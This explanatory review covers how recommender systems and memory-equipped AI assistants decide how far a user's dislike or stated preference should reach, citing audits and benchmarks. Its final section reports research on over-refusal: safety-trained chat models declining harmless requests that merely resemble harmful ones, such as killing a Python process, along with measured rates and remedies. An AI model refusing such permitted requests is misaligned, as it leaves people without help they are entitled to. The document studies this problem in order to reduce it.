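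YouTube extended an apparent liking to a whole topic but limited each block to one channel. For the accounts that watched left-leaning political videos, the topic grew to 28 percent of the homepage, and 26 of those 28 percentage points came from channels the accounts had never watched. A viewer who tries to remove a topic by blocking channels therefore has to block them one by one.

Many people also don't know which button to use. In a survey of American adults that accompanied the audit, 44 percent had not known that "Not interested" existed. People who had used the buttons rated blocking a channel as more effective than "Not interested" (4.1 out of 5 against 3.4), but the audit found that "Not interested" was better at removing a topic. Perhaps blocking seems to work better because users can easily check its result.

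Kaplan and colleagues ran a similar test on TikTok's phone app, with a better way of isolating the effect of each action. They replayed one account's viewing record to create several copies with the same past, then had each copy behave differently. Cooking videos made up 30.5 percent of the feed for copies that kept watching them, 16 percent for copies that skipped them, and 4.75 percent for copies that marked them "Not interested". The last figure was not significantly different from the share for accounts with no known interests. The button had in effect erased the interest, but a user who really disliked cooking would still have seen about one cooking video in twenty.

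They then repeated the comparison 15 times across cooking, fitness and sports betting. "Not interested" worked significantly better than skipping in ten of the 15 runs. Afterward, some accounts began watching the topic again. For accounts that had skipped it, the topic returned in 11 runs, meaning they saw significantly more of it than copies that kept skipping. For accounts that had used "Not interested", it returned in five.

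Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, thinking of users who are trying to give something up. The same response would be correct for someone whose tastes had changed. A change of mind is hard to distinguish from a lapse using viewing data alone, and the consequences of confusing them differ greatly between cooking and gambling. The accounts' behavior was also more persistent than most people's, and it never included a new interest that could have displaced the old one.

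These audits counted how many videos on the unwanted topic remained, so none of them measured overgeneralization. A system that removed gardening, travel and restaurant reviews along with cooking would have scored very well. Finding that error would require counting related videos that the user still wanted.

### Feeds that overreact, and feeds that take instructions

The better-documented cases of overgeneralization begin with something people watched or searched for, like the exam posts. Keverenge (2026), in *YouTube is finally giving you more control over what shows up on your Home feed*, complains that YouTube can treat woodworking as a viewer's new passion after a single woodworking video. That is a journalist's impression, but Kaplan and colleagues measured how quickly a topic can fill a feed when an account keeps watching it. Their accounts watched 25 sports betting videos from search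 results, then every betting video in the next 200 that TikTok offered. Betting made up 44.5 percent of those 200, compared with 1.5 percent for an account that skipped everything.

Gifts can cause the same problem. Suppose someone buys a toy for a nephew, and the shop then recommends toys for weeks. Marking the toys as disliked is a poor remedy because it signals an aversion to toys, and the shop might then stop recommending them when the buyer wants a gift for the nephew's next birthday. Removing the purchase from the history is more accurate, since the purchase was never evidence of the buyer's own taste.

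Platforms have begun to let people describe what they want. In 2025, YouTube tested a feed that some viewers could adjust by typing instructions to a chatbot, and in September 2026 it announced Custom Feeds for viewers in the United States. According to *YouTube Adds Custom Feeds as It Updates Mobile Home Navigation* (EconoTimes, 2026), a viewer enters a subject, an interest or some channels. *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members* (Rijo, 2026) reports that viewers can keep three such feeds, or eight with a paid subscription, and that a prompt expires after 30 days without use. Facebook has introduced a similar feature called "Your Algorithm", according to *अपनी भाषा में लिखकर तैयार करें मनपसंद फीड* (Jagran, 2026), a Hindi news report.

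Separate feeds address a part of the scope problem that buttons don't, by letting viewers limit a preference to a situation. A viewer can keep woodworking for the weekend without having it fill the homepage on a workday. The expiry date is less effective at limiting a preference in time, because it depends on when the viewer last used the feed and not on whether the preference still holds. Requesting a subject also doesn't specify what to avoid within it, so someone who asks for cooking videos may still get the shouting presenter. The audits of YouTube and TikTok tested buttons, so they provide no evidence of how closely these feeds follow a written request.

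### How much a single dislike reveals

A recommender must give dislikes some weight in training before it can respond to them. Many systems learn mainly to predict what a user will watch next, and a rejected video is of little use for that task. In *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders* (2023), Wang, Halpern and colleagues, mostly Google researchers, added a penalty for recommending items that users had rejected. The penalty is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the rejected item. It falls from about 0.22 when p is 0.2 to about 0.01 when p is 0.01, so training pushes p toward zero. Because items share the model's internal features, similar items tend to become less likely too.

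Measuring whether a recommender has become more responsive to dislikes is hard because people who dislike a cooking video have often been watching a lot of cooking. They may still see more of it than other users, even if the dislike worked. The Google team therefore simulated users whose histories differed only in how they reacted to an item, then compared their recommendations. Kaplan and colleagues made a similar comparison from outside the company with their copied accounts. Both methods can show how strongly a system reacts to a dislike, but not whether it applies the dislike to the right set of items.

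A single dislike may also be a poor guide to what a user dislikes most. *CoNRec* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied rejections on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, using product categories as a rough measure of what each user disliked. A user's next rejected item belonged to the user's most disliked category only 7 percent of the time, and to one of the four most disliked 17 percent of the time. With all rejections over the following seven days included, those figures rose to 18 and 48 percent.

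Much of this mismatch comes from the site rather than from fickle users. If a user has rejected several bulky shoes, Taobao's existing filters probably hide most other bulky shoes, so the next rejection has to be about something else. The filters remove the evidence that would show whether they hide too much, as in the hot stove effect.

Chen and colleagues also argue that blocking every category in which a user has rejected something removes too much. In their example, a shopper dislikes bulky footwear, and blocking all footwear would also remove light sandals that the shopper might buy. They do not report how often such blocks remove wanted items.

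Their alternative is a language model that predicts which items a user will reject. It first learns to pick out a rejected item from among items the same user bought. It then trains on longer and longer histories, starting with three days of rejections and adding purchases and other positive signals only at the end. They introduced the positive signals late because an earlier language model had become much worse at predicting rejections when it was given them all at once. Likes far outnumbered dislikes and seem to have drowned them out.

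For each prediction, the model earns a reward of

similarity to the closest future rejection − γ × similarity to the closest future liking,

where γ sets how much the second part counts. The first part encourages the model to apply a dislike to new items, and the second discourages it from reaching items the user will want. In a test where the model had to pick the one rejected item out of 20, accuracy was 65.3 percent without the second part and 69.5 percent with it. The best earlier method scored 34.5 percent, and guessing would score 5 percent.

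Predicting a rejection without a list of candidates was much harder. When the model predicted 20 items, at least one matched a rejection in the next seven days in only 4.4 percent of test cases, against 3.9 percent for the best earlier method. The proposed application would discard any product too similar to a predicted rejection. How far a dislike spreads would then depend on a similarity threshold, much as it depends on the angle between vectors in matrix factorization. The tests used past data, so they don't show how many welcome products such a filter would hide from shoppers.

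### Asking which similarity matters

A recommender can also collect more than a dislike. In a critiquing system, the user responds to a suggestion by asking for something similar but different in one respect, such as a lighter camera or a less violent film. Conversational recommenders can ask for the same information in a dialogue. The user's answer identifies the disliked feature, so the system can keep what the user liked about the item. But the user has to be able and willing to name the problem, and the system needs a feature that corresponds to it.

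*ELIXIR* (Ghazimatin et al., 2021) is designed to get this information without asking users to name a feature. In the paper's example, a system recommends *Fight Club* to Alice and explains the choice by pointing to three films she liked. *Seven Years in Tibet* also stars Brad Pitt, *The Prestige* also has a surprise ending, and *Pulp Fiction* is also violent. Alice likes Pitt and surprise endings but hates violence, and she enjoyed *Pulp Fiction* in spite of it. If she only marked *Fight Club* as disliked, the system couldn't tell which of these features had put her off, so it asks whether she likes what *Fight Club* has in common with each of the other films. She can reject the similarity to *Pulp Fiction* and still keep *Pulp Fiction* among the films she likes.

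The system uses these answers to learn one vector for Alice, w, and adds it to every film's vector before comparing films. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the first number in each vector stands for violence and the second for Brad Pitt, so that *Fight Club* is (1, 1), *Pulp Fiction* is (1, 0) and *Seven Years in Tibet* is (0, 1). *Fight Club* then has a similarity of 0.71 to each of the others. If w is (−0.5, 0), the similarity of *Fight Club* to *Pulp Fiction* falls to 0.45, while its similarity to *Seven Years in Tibet* falls only to 0.60. Violence now counts for less when the system looks for films like the ones Alice enjoyed, but Brad Pitt, the feature she does like, also counts for slightly less.

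The real system used vectors of 20 numbers, which didn't have such clear meanings. The system also applied each answer to pairs of similar films, since no user could judge more than a few of the possible pairs. This saves effort, but it is another inference about how widely an answer applies.

The researchers tested this with 25 computer science students, who each listed 50 films and 50 books they liked, then judged 30 recommendations and 300 pairs of items in each domain. The students liked 37 percent of the top five film recommendations when the recommender used only their judgements of single items, and 59 percent when it used the same number of judgements about pairs. For books, the figure rose from 34 to 53 percent.

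These gains probably overstate the value of asking about similarities. The underlying recommender could use likes for single items but discarded dislikes, so the baseline ignored the objections at issue. With five pairs per film instead of one, the figure was 51 percent, and it was almost the same (50 percent) when the system replaced its explanations with the least similar films from the student's own list. For films at least, which pairs the students judged seems to have mattered less than whether they judged pairs at all. The students were also paid, and each spent about ten hours per domain judging the items and pairs, far longer than most people would spend correcting a feed.

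## How do assistants decide when a remembered preference applies?

An assistant with persistent memory usually works in four steps. It extracts a preference from a conversation, stores it, retrieves it by searching the store or placing the whole store in the prompt, and then writes a reply that either applies the preference or doesn't. Suppose the user types, "Take the smiley out, this is going to my boss." The assistant has to keep the detail "my boss" through all four steps to leave emojis out of the next email to the boss and still put one in a birthday greeting.

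### Writing the note

During extraction, the assistant keeps what it expects to need later and drops the rest. *MemReader* (2026) points out that a model that does this in one pass often writes vague notes when the conversation relied on pronouns, omissions or references to earlier remarks. People often state the limits of a preference this way. If a user typed "not in this one" and the note omitted what "this one" meant, the note would read like a general dislike.

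*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants keep a preference within its limits. For example, a user's liking for concise writing should not make the assistant skip the detailed requirements of a team report. With the full past conversation in its prompt, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 79 percent of these cases correctly. When notes from the memory systems Mem0 and LightMem replaced the conversation, it answered 28 and 33 percent correctly. It followed the out-of-scope preference in 21 and 20 percent of cases with the notes, only slightly more than the 17 percent with the full conversation. Most of the new errors were therefore of other kinds, perhaps because the notes had lost details that the task needed. The model did slightly better with a third memory system, A-Mem, than with the full conversation, so not all memory systems have this problem.

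A store can also lose a preference's scope by keeping every preference in one undivided list. Some newer designs file memories by user and agent, as in *Who Remembers What?* (2026), or attach conditions for when to use or avoid them, as in *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026). *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) only grouped the memories in the prompt by area of life, which reduced leakage between areas by 8.8 percent on average across seven models. A heading such as "work" could keep the emoji rule out of the birthday greeting, but it would not separate the boss from a teammate.

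### Retrieving by resemblance

CIPHER, an early method for writing assistants, ties each preference to the context in which the assistant learned it. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, along with a general framework called PRELUDE. After a user edits a draft, CIPHER prompts a language model to describe the preference that best explains the edit. It stores the description with a vector that represents the context, such as the document the user was working from. When a new document arrives, CIPHER finds the stored contexts with the most similar vectors, merges their preferences into one description, and adds it to the prompt.

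CIPHER applies a remembered preference in contexts similar to the one where it was learned, so nobody has to write down the preference's limits. Gao and colleagues tested it for 200 rounds on each of two tasks, summarizing documents and writing emails, with GPT-4 simulating the user. The simulated user's preferences depended on where the source document came from. For example, emails about a personal problem had to be informal and have no closing, while reports to superiors had to be structured and respectful. CIPHER was never told the source, but its drafts needed less editing in total than those from the methods they compared it with.

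The test suited the method, since documents from one source tend to resemble one another. But an email to the boss might resemble a chat with a teammate about the same project more than it resembles another email to the boss. CIPHER could then apply the emoji rule to the wrong message.

CIPHER also relies heavily on the absence of objections. When the user changes little or nothing, it records the preference it just used as correct for the new context. That is safe only if users nearly always object to what they dislike (q close to 1). Otherwise, CIPHER extends the preference to contexts where it doesn't apply.

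Similarity is an even worse guide when the situation matters more than the topic. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for audio to fall asleep to, and the memory search returns their liking for music with a strong rhythm. Lu and colleagues tested this with pairs of situations. The user makes the same request in both, but the remembered preference should guide the answer in only one. A classifier that also read the situation judged the preference relevant to both situations in 98.6 percent of pairs. But when they had it judge separately whether the preference should apply, it recommended using the preference 62.7 percentage points more often in the situations where it fitted than in those where it didn't.

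A language model can instead read the past conversations. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 756 histories, each containing eight earlier sessions with a simulated user and one new request. In one, a researcher wants papers with Dr. Chen to focus on classical methods, because the two have disagreed before, but wants computational methods in papers with Dr. Park. In one third of the histories, the user had the opposite preference in another context. In another third, the user's preference had changed within the same context.

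The ten models had to state the preference that mattered for the new request. None exceeded 50 percent precision, so at least half of what each model stated was not part of the true preference. None exceeded 65 percent recall, so each model missed at least 35 percent of the true preference. All ten date from early 2025 or before, and newer models may do better. But real conversations could be harder, because each session depended on a single factor that the user named at the start.

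Retrieval can cause undergeneralization too. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reports that retrieval systems sometimes stored a preference about how to assist a user and then failed to find it when it was relevant. Placing the whole memory in the prompt avoids that problem. When Yoon and colleagues did so with ten models and asked them to list the user's preferences, every model recalled them all, but the models still had to decide which ones to use.

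### When the recipient changes

BenchPreS, a benchmark that Yoon and colleagues published in March 2026, tests that decision. It has 10 user profiles, each with about 152 facts and preferences. Five entries in each profile are preferences about the assistant's role, style, tone, expressive markers such as emojis, and what to call the user. The models wrote messages for 39 pairs of a recipient and a task, such as applying to a bank officer for a loan. On average, 3.3 of the five preferences were inappropriate for the message.

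The models used between 38 and 86 percent of the preferences they should have left out. One opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" Another described a tenant's rental history in the voice of a comedian. Preferences for emojis and nicknames were especially hard to keep out. Yoon and colleagues suggest that models treat these preferences as simple instructions about wording.

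They also report that models that applied more of the fitting preferences tended to misapply more of the others, as if each model had a general tendency to apply preferences, whether or not they fit. The comparison across models is weak evidence for this, because the correlation between the two rates is about 0.49 across the ten models but only about 0.07 without Mistral 7B, a small model that applied few preferences of either kind. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 applied fitting preferences at nearly the same rate (89 and 87 percent), but Gemini misapplied the others more than twice as often (86 against 41 percent). Comparisons within a model are more convincing. Turning on reasoning raised both rates in both model families they tested.

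The benchmark contains mostly clear cases. Yoon and colleagues dropped ten of their original 49 contexts, including a message to an ex-partner about shared responsibilities, because people might judge them differently. Three of the researchers then labelled the rest independently and kept only unanimous judgements. This filtering makes the failures more striking but removes many near-scope cases. The labels also record what the annotators considered appropriate in formal writing, not what a particular user meant, and someone on friendly terms with their financial adviser might want the emoji.

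### When only the situation changes

PairPref, which Lu and colleagues published in September 2026, has 1,227 pairs of situations covering 45 preferences. The preference and the request are the same in both situations of a pair. For example, a user who likes mouth-numbingly hot food asks what to order at a noodle place. In the first situation, the user is eating alone. In the second, the user is sharing a bowl with someone who has been hiccuping after trying the table sauce.

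When the eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, chose from four written replies, they picked suitable ones for both situations in 23.6 to 66.4 percent of pairs. When they wrote the replies themselves, both were right in only 3.6 to 18.3 percent of pairs. The models used the preference in both situations in 71 to 92 percent of pairs. These figures were almost the same for pairs where the model had already picked the right replies from the list.

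For the customer who prefers hand-poured coffee, Claude Opus 5 picked the right reply in both situations. It chose the pour-over when the customer had enough credit for it and the house drip when the credit covered only the self-serve urn. But when it wrote its own answer to the second situation, it began "Skip the urn" and recommended getting coffee later at another shop, which followed the preference but didn't address the order the customer had asked about.

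That verdict is debatable, because someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might prefer to wait. Two annotators agreed on 99.25 percent of judgements about whether the preference applied in a sample of 200 pairs, but those pairs came from a revised version of the test that the models had not been given.

The scoring was also strict. A pair failed if the second answer relied on the preference even implicitly. Lu and colleagues excluded answers that offered one choice for each situation, although a user might find them helpful. A single language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged all the written answers. Some answers matched the preference by chance. In a control that left the preference out of the prompt, the models' average scores for using it in the unsuitable situation were between 7.5 and 15.8 out of 100. With the preference in the prompt, the same models scored between 64.7 and 84.2,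 so chance matches explain only a small part of the problem.

### Telling the model to be selective

The simplest remedy is an instruction to use memories only where they fit. On BenchPreS it worked very well for some models.

| Model | Misapplied, default prompt | Misapplied, selectivity prompt | Correctly applied, default prompt | Correctly applied, selectivity prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.48% | 12.80% | 88.69% | 84.87% |
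| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.15% | 40.68% | 87.63% | 84.84% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 52.99% | 14.04% | 87.93% | 84.75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.95% | 21.52% | 87.33% | 86.55% |

Gemini 3 Pro went from the worst of these models to the best while losing few of the preferences that did fit. This also counts against the idea that models differ only in how readily they apply preferences, since reducing that tendency would have lowered both rates together. The benchmark therefore largely measured how models behave by default, and its default prompt followed a template that OpenAI used for ChatGPT's memory in September 2025.

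The prompt may have worked so well because a crude rule, such as "no jokes in official letters", solves most of BenchPreS. No such rule solves PairPref, where an instruction distinguishing whether a preference is true from whether it applies raised GPT-6 Astra's success from 17.9 to 26.8 percent. The five models that completed the test still applied the preference to both situations in 54 to 85.5 percent of pairs.

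A general warning can also suppress preferences that should apply. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate, its accuracy fell by 13 to 21 percentage points on tasks that called for personalization. Asking "Are you sure?" after the answer was worse, lowering average accuracy by 10 to 28 points depending on the memory system. Feng and colleagues tested a reminder to judge whether each memory applies on failures from a commercial assistant. The reminder cut the share of cases with every preference handled correctly from 48 to 13 percent.

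### Good judgement, bad replies

In September 2026, Jang and colleagues looked for the step at which models go wrong when they apply a remembered preference where it doesn't belong. A model could fail to identify that the preference doesn't apply, identify this but still decide to use it, or decide not to use it but do so anyway when writing. All three failures would produce the same output, such as an email with an unwanted emoji.

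In the first test, four open models only labelled each preference "Apply" or "Suppress". Gemma 4 31B correctly labelled 99 percent of the BenchPreS preferences that it should have suppressed. But when it wrote messages, the same preferences showed up so strongly that a judge model scored their leakage at 9.44 on a scale from 1 to 10.

How well models seem to recognize when a preference applies depends partly on how they are tested. In RPEval, a benchmark by Feng and colleagues, models label each preference as one to ignore, one that can support the answer, or one that should dominate it. People recognized 86 percent of the preferences to ignore, while GPT-5 recognized 12 percent and the best model 38 percent. Jang and colleagues tested models on a version of RPEval with only two labels, and those models correctly suppressed 74 to 81 percent of stated preferences. They were newer models, but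 removing the "support" label may also have helped, since it is a likely choice when a model is uncertain.

Jang and colleagues used linear probes to test whether the knowledge is still present while a model writes. These are simple classifiers that take a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally, as input. The researchers trained a probe on hidden states from the labelling task and tested it on those from the writing task. In the middle and later layers, the probe separated the two kinds of preference with a score of 0.8 to 1.0, where guessing would score 0.5. The information was therefore still present during writing, though a probe can't show that the model uses it.

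Next, the models wrote their labels and then a reply in a single response. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, replies more often followed a wrong label than ignored a right one. The labels were also worse than before. Ministral 3 8B correctly suppressed 84 percent of unsuitable preferences when it only had to judge them, but only 19 percent when it also had to write a reply. Longer reasoning did not help. GPT-OSS-20B's leakage on BenchPreS was about 8 with either a low or a high reasoning budget.

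### Sensitivity and bias

A model could be labelling worse for two reasons. It might no longer be able to distinguish suitable from unsuitable preferences, which is a loss of sensitivity. Or it might distinguish them as well as before but lean toward applying everything, which is a bias. Jang and colleagues separated these with a decision score, read from the probabilities the model gives to each label:

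s = log p(Apply) − log p(Suppress).

The model chooses "Apply" when the score s is above zero. Suppose the emoji preference scores 2 for a birthday greeting and −1 for an email to the boss, so both decisions are correct. If a request to write the message adds 2.4 to both scores, they become 4.4 and 1.4. The gap between them is still 3, so the model has lost no sensitivity, but it now wrongly applies the preference to the email as well.

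Sensitivity was the probability that a randomly chosen suitable preference scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuitable one. Bias was the average shift in the two groups' scores. The three prompts differed only in their second step, which was missing in one version, an instruction to print a fixed phrase in another, and an instruction to write a reply in the third. The scores were read before the model wrote anything, so any difference between versions could come only from the instruction.

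The instruction to write a reply raised the scores in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by between 0.30 and 5.17. The fixed phrase had little effect or lowered them, so the increase did not come from simply having a second step. Sensitivity changed by no more than the margin of error in 11 of the 12 combinations, so most of the effect was bias. Sensitivity did fall slightly in nine of them, so the instruction may also have made the models a little worse at distinguishing preferences.

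### Subtracting one number

If the instruction adds roughly the same amount to every score, subtracting that amount should correct the decisions. Jang and colleagues estimated the shift, λ, from a fifth of the cases and used s − λ in place of s. In the example, a λ of 2.4 restores the scores of 2 and −1. On BenchPreS, the share of unsuitable preferences suppressed rose from 15 to 71 percent for Ministral 3 8B and from 80 to 92 percent for Qwen3.5-27B.

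The written replies improved less on RPEval, where leakage with stated preferences fell by only 0.3 to 0.4 points for three models and not at all for Gemma. The right correction also depends on the material. Gemma's measured shift was 5.17 on BenchPreS and 0.30 on the stated preferences in RPEval, so a λ estimated on formal letters could make an assistant ignore suitable preferences elsewhere. Because the correction shifts every score equally, it also can't help where the model ranks an unsuitable preference above a suitable one.

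A second remedy avoids the shift by asking for the labels in a separate call, then giving them to the model when it writes. The table shows leakage on BenchPreS, where lower is better.

| Model | Reply only | Labels and reply in one call | Labels in a separate call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 9.33 | 8.62 | 2.71 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 9.04 | 6.87 | 3.32 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 9.51 | 3.12 | 1.84 |
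| Gemma 4 31B | 9.44 | 1.83 | 1.06 |

The separate call helped much less when the models had to infer preferences from past conversations. Leakage then stayed between 4.9 and 6.2, and for the two Ministral models it was higher than when one call produced both the labels and the reply. These four models are much smaller than the leading ones. The gap between choosing and writing in PairPref suggests that larger models have a similar bias, but PairPref's written options may have helped by showing the models what setting the preference aside would look like.

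### What the user would have asked for

Feng and colleagues proposed a remedy that uses what a request leaves out to infer whether a preference applies. A user who wanted strongly rhythmic music to fall asleep to would mention it, because that is unusual. A plain request for sleep audio is therefore evidence that the user's preference for rhythmic music doesn't apply. A robot can learn from a push in a similar way, by considering what else the person could have done.

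RP-Reasoner lists what the user might want done with a remembered preference, such as ignoring it or following it closely. For each possible intention, a language model predicts how the user would have worded the request and compares that with the actual wording. The system also ranks the intentions by how plausible they are given the user's memories alone, then picks the one with the best combined rank. On the commercial assistant's failures, it handled every preference correctly in 73 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent for a plain prompt. On the harder cases in RPEval, the figure rose from 1 to 24 percent.

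The method depends on people mentioning what is unusual. A user who assumes the assistant remembers their tastes may not mention them, and the system could then wrongly ignore a preference the user was counting on.

### People judging answers based on their own memories

CUPID, BenchPreS, PairPref and RPEval used invented users, so nobody could say whether a reply had respected what the user meant. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study of 87 real people, who built memory profiles from their own ChatGPT histories and recent experiences. They then compared pairs of answers to their own past questions. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, one with the participant's memories and one without.

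When the prompt told the model to use memories where relevant, participants preferred the answer with memories in 38.7 percent of comparisons, preferred the one without in 41.9 percent, and had no preference in the rest. When the prompt encouraged the model to use memories whenever possible, the figures were 34.6 and 49.3 percent. The researchers had selected pairs in which memory changed the answer substantially, so these rates don't describe everyday use. Participants were also not very consistent. Ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later and favoured the same answer 68 percent of the time.

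Automatic judges favored personalized answers much more often than participants did. In the comparisons where participants had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memories 45 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 chose it 67.2 percent of the time, and an existing reward model that could see the memories chose it 81.1 percent of the time. This result does not show that the judges' scores in BenchPreS and PairPref are biased, because those judges had a different task, mainly detecting whether a reply used a preference. But developers who trained an assistant using a reward model with this tendency could teach it to apply preferences more often than users want.

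*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also describes a model trained on the participants' choices. It predicted the clear preferences of new participants with 72.8 percent accuracy, compared with 58.1 percent for GPT-5.2. The number of headings and the length of the answer had the most weight, but adding features about memory raised accuracy from 67.0 to 72.8 percent. Participants tended to prefer answers that used relevant memories and made justified assumptions about the user. Because they rated whole answers, their choices show when people tend to welcome personalization but not where any one preference should have stopped applying.

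## When does training against a fault reach too far, and when not far enough?

A developer who finds a fault in a model usually collects cases of it, pairs each with better behaviour, and trains the model on the pairs. This changes the model itself, so it affects every user, and nobody can read the change to check its limits as they could with a note in an assistant's memory. The model may then avoid things the developer never minded, or keep the fault in situations the examples didn't include.

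### Refusals that spread to harmless requests

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests from examples that pair such requests with refusals. Many also refuse harmless requests that sound similar, which researchers call over-refusal. A model might decline to explain how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a computer program. The developers objected to helping with harm, and these harmless requests fall just outside that objection.

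Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, tracked over-refusal while training three small models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. As the models refused more harmful requests, they also refused more harmless requests that resembled them. The two larger models ended up refusing more than 90 percent of harmful requests, but their refusals of the harmless lookalikes passed 20 percent. In the smallest model, the chance of refusing an ordinary request, such as describing how a hurricane forms, reached about 10 percent during the early and middle stages of training.

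Their explanation is that training on one request changes the response to another roughly in proportion to how similarly the model processes the two. A person sees a question about "terminating" people you don't like as very different from one about eliminating jobs at your company, but the models processed such pairs very similarly throughout training, so a refusal learned for one carried over to the other.

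Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for the wording responsible. One harmful request in their paper asks for help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. Most of its wording is innocent, since people ask for help and make videos for many reasons. But training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model can learn to associate the innocent wording with refusing too. The researchers call such wording a refusal trigger.

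To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, remove the harmful part of each training request. A request about breaking into a locked filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. GPT-4o then reworded the harmless requests to be less and less like the originals. The most distant version of the example left out the filing cabinet and was only about safely obtaining documents from an office.

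Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 modified to refuse very little turned down 4 percent of the cleaned-up requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused 100 percent of them, and still refused 96 percent of the most heavily reworded ones.

Those two figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model trained only on refusals may refuse almost anything. A better test is a model whose training also included harmless requests with helpful answers and gave them four times the weight. It refused 71 percent of the cleaned-up requests and 45 percent of the most heavily reworded ones. Refusals therefore became rarer as the wording moved away from the training examples, but they were still far too common.

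### What 248 harmless examples did

As a remedy, Xue and colleagues then paired 248 of the cleaned-up requests with helpful answers and trained the model on these alongside the harmful requests and refusals. For comparison, they replaced the 248 with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers.

| Share of requests refused | Before safety training | With 22,000 generic examples | With 248 matched examples |
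|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat requests | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Hard lookalikes | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |

The matched examples worked much better than the generic ones, but the model then let through 8.0 percent of the harmful requests in one test instead of 1.4 percent. The difference was larger (25.3 against 8.2 percent) when the researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers instead of giving it answers to copy. The paper describes the remedy as bringing refusals below their original level, but its results show them above that level on almost every test.

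The results on maths problems suggest that the comparison makes the remedy look better than it is. School maths problems share little wording with harmful requests, so a model that refuses 96 percent of them is over-refusing far beyond requests that resemble harmful ones. Lu and colleagues used nearly as many generic examples from the same collection and found much milder over-refusal. Perhaps the training by Xue and colleagues gave the refusals so much weight that the generic examples had little effect.

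Another of their comparisons avoids this problem. They built the harmless examples from reworded requests that could leave out one detail of the original, such as the word "legally". Refusals of ordinary chat requests rose from 21 to 55 percent, about as high as with the generic collection. The harmless examples seem to have limited refusals only when they very closely resembled the harmful ones.

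### Why the lookalikes move

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, worked out when a training step on harmful requests makes a lookalike more likely to be refused. They start from the model's preference for refusing a given request,

m = log p(refusal) − log p(helpful answer).

If m is negative, the model favours the helpful answer. Each training example pushes the model's internal settings in some direction, called its gradient. Let ḡ be the average gradient from the harmful requests, g_r the gradient from teaching the model to refuse the lookalike, and g_h the gradient from teaching it to help. A small training step of size η on the harmful requests then changes m by about

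η ḡ · (g_r − g_h).

Training a model to refuse harmful requests also makes it more likely to refuse a harmless lookalike whenever the training pushes the model in a direction more like refusing the lookalike than helping with it. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.2 of refusing to explain how to stop a program and 0.8 of explaining it. The log-odds of refusal, m, is then about −1.4. If many small training steps on harmful requests add 2 to m, refusal becomes almost twice as likely as explanation, although no training example mentioned programs.

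Chen and colleagues found that training on different harmful requests pushed the model in very similar directions, partly because refusals are so repetitive, and the effects therefore added up. Training on harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, paired with helpful answers, pushed the model in more varied directions, so the effects added up less.

Their method, GOAL, removes the part of each lookalike's push that lies along the main directions of the refusals. It also trains the model to represent harmful requests and lookalikes differently. They compared GOAL with ordinary training on similarly built data, which also included lookalikes with helpful answers. They also compared it with the method from Lu and colleagues, which teaches a model to separate the two kinds of request before it learns to refuse.

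| Share of hard lookalikes answered | Unchanged model | Ordinary training with lookalikes | Separation first | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 26.5% | 66.0% | 73.0% | 77.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 20.0% | 59.0% | 61.9% | 73.0% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 62.3% | 58.1% | 63.0% | 70.1% |

For the two Llama models, most of the improvement came from including just 100 lookalikes in the training data. The same data made Gemma slightly worse on this test, so adding such counterexamples doesn't reliably fix the problem on its own.

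The first column also roughly shows how common over-refusal has been. The 13-billion-parameter Llama model answered only a fifth of these lookalikes, though the test's makers picked them because they were hard for strong models. On XSTest, a hand-written set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the same model answered 75 percent. But these models date from 2023 and early 2024 and are much smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so their refusal rates don't indicate how often a current assistant turns away a harmless request.

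### One direction for refusing harm, several for refusing by mistake

In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested whether a developer could fix over-refusal in Llama-3.1-8B by reducing refusal slightly everywhere, which would work if over-refusal were just too much refusal. They built on a 2024 finding that refusals of harmful requests depend largely on a single direction in the model's hidden states.

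To find the refusal direction, they average the hidden states for harmful requests that the model refused, then subtract the average for harmless requests that it answered. To reduce refusals, they remove each hidden state's component along that direction. In two dimensions, if the hidden state is (3, 4) and the refusal direction is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), with the component at right angles to the refusal direction unchanged.

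The mistaken refusals came from harmless tasks with alarming content, such as translating a sentence about making chlorine gas into French or judging the sentiment of a question about killing someone. The direction for these refusals overlapped only partly with the direction for harmful requests (a cosine similarity of 0.41 at one layer), and it varied with the task. The model's internal representation of a refused translation stayed close to those of other translations and apart from those of refused harmful requests.

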